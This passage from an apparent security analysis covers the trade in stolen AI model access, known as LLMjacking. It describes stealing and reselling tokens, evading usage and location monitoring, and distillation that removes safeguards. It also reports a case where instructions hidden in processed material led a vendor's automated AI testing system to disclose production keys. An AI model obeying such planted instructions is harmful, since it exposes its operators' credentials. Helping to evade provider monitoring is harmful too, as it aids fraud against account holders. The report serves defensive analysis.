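| Average duration | Where the figure comes from | Average accounts in use |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | Default life of Anthropic's short-lived access tokens | 0.002 |
| Seven days | Longest life of an API key in Defense Access | 0.38 |
| Two weeks | The April group, up to the press report | 0.77 |
| Three weeks | The key stolen by ShinyHunters affiliates | 1.15 |
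| 59 days | The xAI key, counted from the warning | 3.2 |

These cases are too few to establish how long a compromise typically lasts. They exclude compromises that are still undiscovered, which makes the typical duration look too short. Keys that providers revoke within minutes are also mostly missing because they rarely make the news, which has the opposite effect.

Better data exists on how long stolen credentials stay valid. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* examined data that infostealers had taken from 5,871 computers and a seller had released for free on Telegram on 2 August 2026. The data contained 561 session tokens for Anthropic accounts, of which 164 (29%) had not expired. The share was 71% for Microsoft and 94% for Google, which suggests that a token's life depends largely on the service that issues it. The study also found 24 API keys for AI services that still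 worked.

An unexpired token may still fail because the owner has signed out or the provider has ended the session. But the seller gave this data away to attract subscribers, so paying customers probably get fresher data.

Thieves can also move quickly. Decoy servers run by the company Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions around the turn of the year, according to Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*. Once an unprotected AI server appeared in public scan results, attempts to exploit it began within hours. These attacks targeted open servers, not leaked keys, but criminals use similar automated searches to find keys in public code.

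In May 2026 an intruder took over a company's cloud identity and sent nearly 200,000 requests to AI models in two minutes, before the service began limiting the traffic. Business Standard's *LLMJacking*, which relays this case from a CrowdStrike report, adds that many of the requests seemed to come from the intruder's own customers. At that speed, an intruder could do a lot in an hour. The formula measures how long outsiders have access, but not how much they get done. Someone who already has a list of targets and prepared prompts may need only the first few minutes.

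### The trade in stolen AI access

Criminals have turned stolen AI accounts into a business that security researchers call LLMjacking. Google's threat-intelligence group and Mandiant described it in *The Rise of LLMJacking*, published on 2 November 2026, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*. Mandiant had responded to several incidents during the year. Intruders ran up more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day at some organizations, and a total of $1 million at some before anyone cut them off, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*.

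Some criminals break into companies and steal their keys to AI models, and others run what Google calls LLM Mixers, which pool stolen keys and sell access to subscribers. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) describes a mixer called Jet Night that charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of supposedly top models, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. A criminal who supplied Jet Night with keys made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million.

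Google's researchers have seen access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on sale at discounts of up to 97%, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. Some sellers offer "guaranteed access", which means they replace the buyer's account for free if the AI company blocks it.

Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, found that some resellers get cheap access without theft, by opening large numbers of fake accounts to collect free trial credits. Others sell stolen session tokens with software that checks whether each token still works.

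The average price of an AI account on criminal forums more than doubled in 2026. Jamie Collier of Google told Infor.pl that company accounts sell for much more than private ones. Rising prices suggest that demand has grown faster than the supply of stolen accounts, and they give thieves a reason to steal more.

None of this research describes Mythos access for sale. An advertisement for it would be weak evidence that the seller had access, because some sellers cheat their customers. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that offered cheap Claude access but passed its customers' requests to a different model and stole their account details.

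Anthropic reports that criminal groups are trying to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programs. A Russian-speaking criminal hid instructions in material that an AI vendor's automated testing system processed, and the system disclosed its production keys for several AI providers. The same attacker then targeted about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. More than a dozen approaches failed. Like the April incident, the attempt went through vendors, but this attacker apparently had no contractor with the right permission.

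### What replacement does to revocation

When a seller of stolen accounts guarantees replacements, the provider may interrupt a buyer's access for only minutes by closing an account. If the seller keeps ten buyers supplied, outsiders are using ten accounts at any time, however quickly the provider closes each one.

Closing accounts faster still helps, because the seller has to steal more of them. To keep ten buyers supplied for a year, the seller needs about 260 accounts if each lasts two weeks and 87,600 if each lasts an hour. Whether the seller can keep the guarantee depends on how many accounts there are to steal.

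The supply of access tokens for ordinary models is large. The free data that Okta examined was one small release among many, and it contained Anthropic tokens from 404 computers. A well-funded user can also replace banned accounts quickly. Anthropic says it banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, and that the traffic soon moved to a second pool of accounts.

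Sellers would find it much harder to supply buyers with access from a restricted program. If 200 organizations each had the maximum of 25 users, there would be 5,000 logins to steal. If each stolen login lasted an hour, a seller supplying ten buyers around the clock would use them all up in three weeks, even if every theft succeeded. The seller could last longer by stealing again from computers that were still infected. But hardware keys and registered network addresses would make each theft difficult, so a guarantee of Mythos access would probably be too expensive to honor.

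That advantage shrinks as the program grows. With hundreds of thousands of holders, many of them in a tier with lighter checks, a seller would have far more accounts to choose from. This is a reason to worry about expansion beyond the higher chance of a first leak.

There is also some evidence that revoking stolen keys hurts sellers. Markovic reports that Jet Night announced several outages to its customers. The outages probably occurred because victims had discovered the thefts and revoked their keys, but the service continued to sell access.

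An intruder can also create new credentials inside a single victim's account. Anthropic found criminals doing this to keep their access after the victim changed the old credentials. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that one attacker in Google's investigation continually created and deleted short-lived service accounts to get around usage limits. Deleting only the stolen key would have left this attacker with other means of access.

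The provider could suspend the partner's whole workspace until someone has checked every credential in it. This is easy with a hosted model, as the June shutdown showed, but it also stops the partner's legitimate work, perhaps while the partner is using the model to fight an attack. A provider that fears doing this to a hospital may wait for better evidence while the intruder keeps access.

### What monitoring can see

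To detect a stolen account, a provider can look for a change in the source, number or content of its requests.

Heavy use is the easiest to notice. Many victims of the trade learn about it from the bill, like the software architect in Kirk's account who was charged $25,000 for unauthorized use. In IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*, Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig says that an attacker using 2 billion tokens (pieces of text) a day may cause a visible spike, while one who uses much less can go unnoticed. One group of thieves tested stolen keys with requests too small to set off the victims' alerts, according to Markovic.

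An intruder who wants Mythos to find one flaw in one product doesn't need to run up a large bill. The partner may also have free usage credits, in which case its finance department is unlikely to notice the misuse. Even a large increase in usage can look normal at an organization that has just started using AI. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat-intelligence group, considers this an especially good time for intruders to get in unnoticed, according to LB.ua.

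Login locations can help catch careless thieves. A login from London followed ten minutes later by one from Singapore is worth checking. But Okta describes browsers built for using stolen sessions that let a thief route traffic through another location to avoid such alarms. The mixers also hide where requests come from. Blocking every address the partner has not registered protects better than raising an alarm about unfamiliar ones, but an intruder who works through the partner's own computer will get past both measures.

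A newer technique, device-bound session credentials, ties a session to the computer where the user signed in, so a copied token fails elsewhere. Chrome has supported it on Windows since version 145, but each website also has to add support, and Okta considers the technique to be at an early stage. Device binding wouldn't stop an intruder who controls the original computer.

The remaining signal is the content of the requests. In FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio argues that an intruder with stolen credentials may at first look like the employee, but is revealed by activity outside that person's normal routine. This is plausible when an accountant's account suddenly starts scanning networks, but much less helpful for a security team, whose normal routine includes scanning networks, studying malware and writing exploits.

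Security work varies a lot from week to week. A tester with a new client might start probing systems that have never appeared in the account's requests. During an emergency, a team might work all night and send ten times as many requests as usual. A monitoring system would look for these same changes to detect a stolen account.

False alarms make it harder to stop unauthorized use quickly. Suppose a program has 5,000 approved users, 20 accounts are stolen each year, and monitoring wrongly flags 1% of users each day. Staff would have to investigate 50 false alarms a day, or about 18,000 a year, to find the 20 stolen accounts. Less sensitive monitoring would miss more intruders, and automatically cutting off every flagged account would regularly interrupt defenders' work.

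Partners could help detect unauthorized use because they know which tests they have scheduled, whose systems those tests cover and who is on vacation. If a partner gave the provider a list of approved targets, the provider could question requests about anything else. The provider could also ask a second employee at the partner to confirm an unusual job. Both measures would take up defenders' time, and many requests to find a flaw in code don't include a target to check against the list.

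Limits on use restrict an intruder even if no one has detected them. Google's report recommends spending caps, quotas for each model and keys that work only with certain models, according to Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*. An account limited to 1,000 requests a day would need 200 days to send what the intruder in CrowdStrike's case sent in two minutes. A team that scans large amounts of code would need a much higher limit, so its account would be worth more to a thief.

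### What an intruder keeps after access ends

An intruder keeps the model's answers after access is revoked. These may include a list of unknown software flaws, or exploits that work without the model. Either stays useful until the software's owner releases a patch and users install it, which often takes months.

Anthropic describes a group of Chinese-speaking hackers that had Claude search the software of network devices for flaws, write exploits and test them on copies of the products. One automated process found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. The group kept the exploits that worked in a private collection. Anthropic banned the accounts but could not delete the collection.

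An intruder may also have used the model to break into other systems, and that access doesn't depend on the stolen account. The activist who used stolen keys hid malicious code in one victim's backups, so restoring them would have infected the victim again.

Records of the intruder's requests could undo some of this damage. If the provider or the partner can see which programs the intruder examined, it can warn the owners and tell them what to fix first. This is a reason to keep the records even if they don't help catch the intruder. But if records are kept for only 30 days, and the intrusion had lasted as long as the xAI key kept working, the first four weeks of requests would be gone.

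Outputs can also help train another model, a method called distillation. The trainer collects a strong model's answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them, and trains a weaker model to imitate them. The weaker model acquires some of the strong one's abilities, but not its safeguards. In Anthropic's experiments, a distilled model could gain dangerous cyber or biological abilities even when the collected answers contained little about those subjects. Like copied weights, a distilled model can still be used after access to the original is cut off.

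Anthropic accuses Alibaba of conducting more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 and using them to train its Qwen models. Google has faced similar campaigns, some with more than 100 million prompts, according to Techzine. Anthropic has seen no such attempt against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5.

Distillation on this scale takes far more requests than finding a flaw, so limits on use defend better against distillation than against the search for flaws. At its peak, the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account. At that rate, one stolen Mythos account would yield about 12,000 exchanges in two weeks, or only 36 in an hour. The smallest campaign for which Anthropic gives a total, by the Chinese company Xiaomi, involved more than 400,000 exchanges. Anthropic found that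 fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected can still bring large gains, so 12,000 may still be harmful, though 36 probably would not be.

Someone who wants a model with strong hacking skills may also find an easier source than a restricted account. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Z.ai tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities before releasing GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that ranked first on Epoch AI's cyber index. Fable's safeguards stopped the attempt, and Z.ai's staff turned to an older Claude model and another US company's top model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. If Anthropic's account is right, answers from generally available models helped shorten the head start that restricting Mythos was meant to provide.
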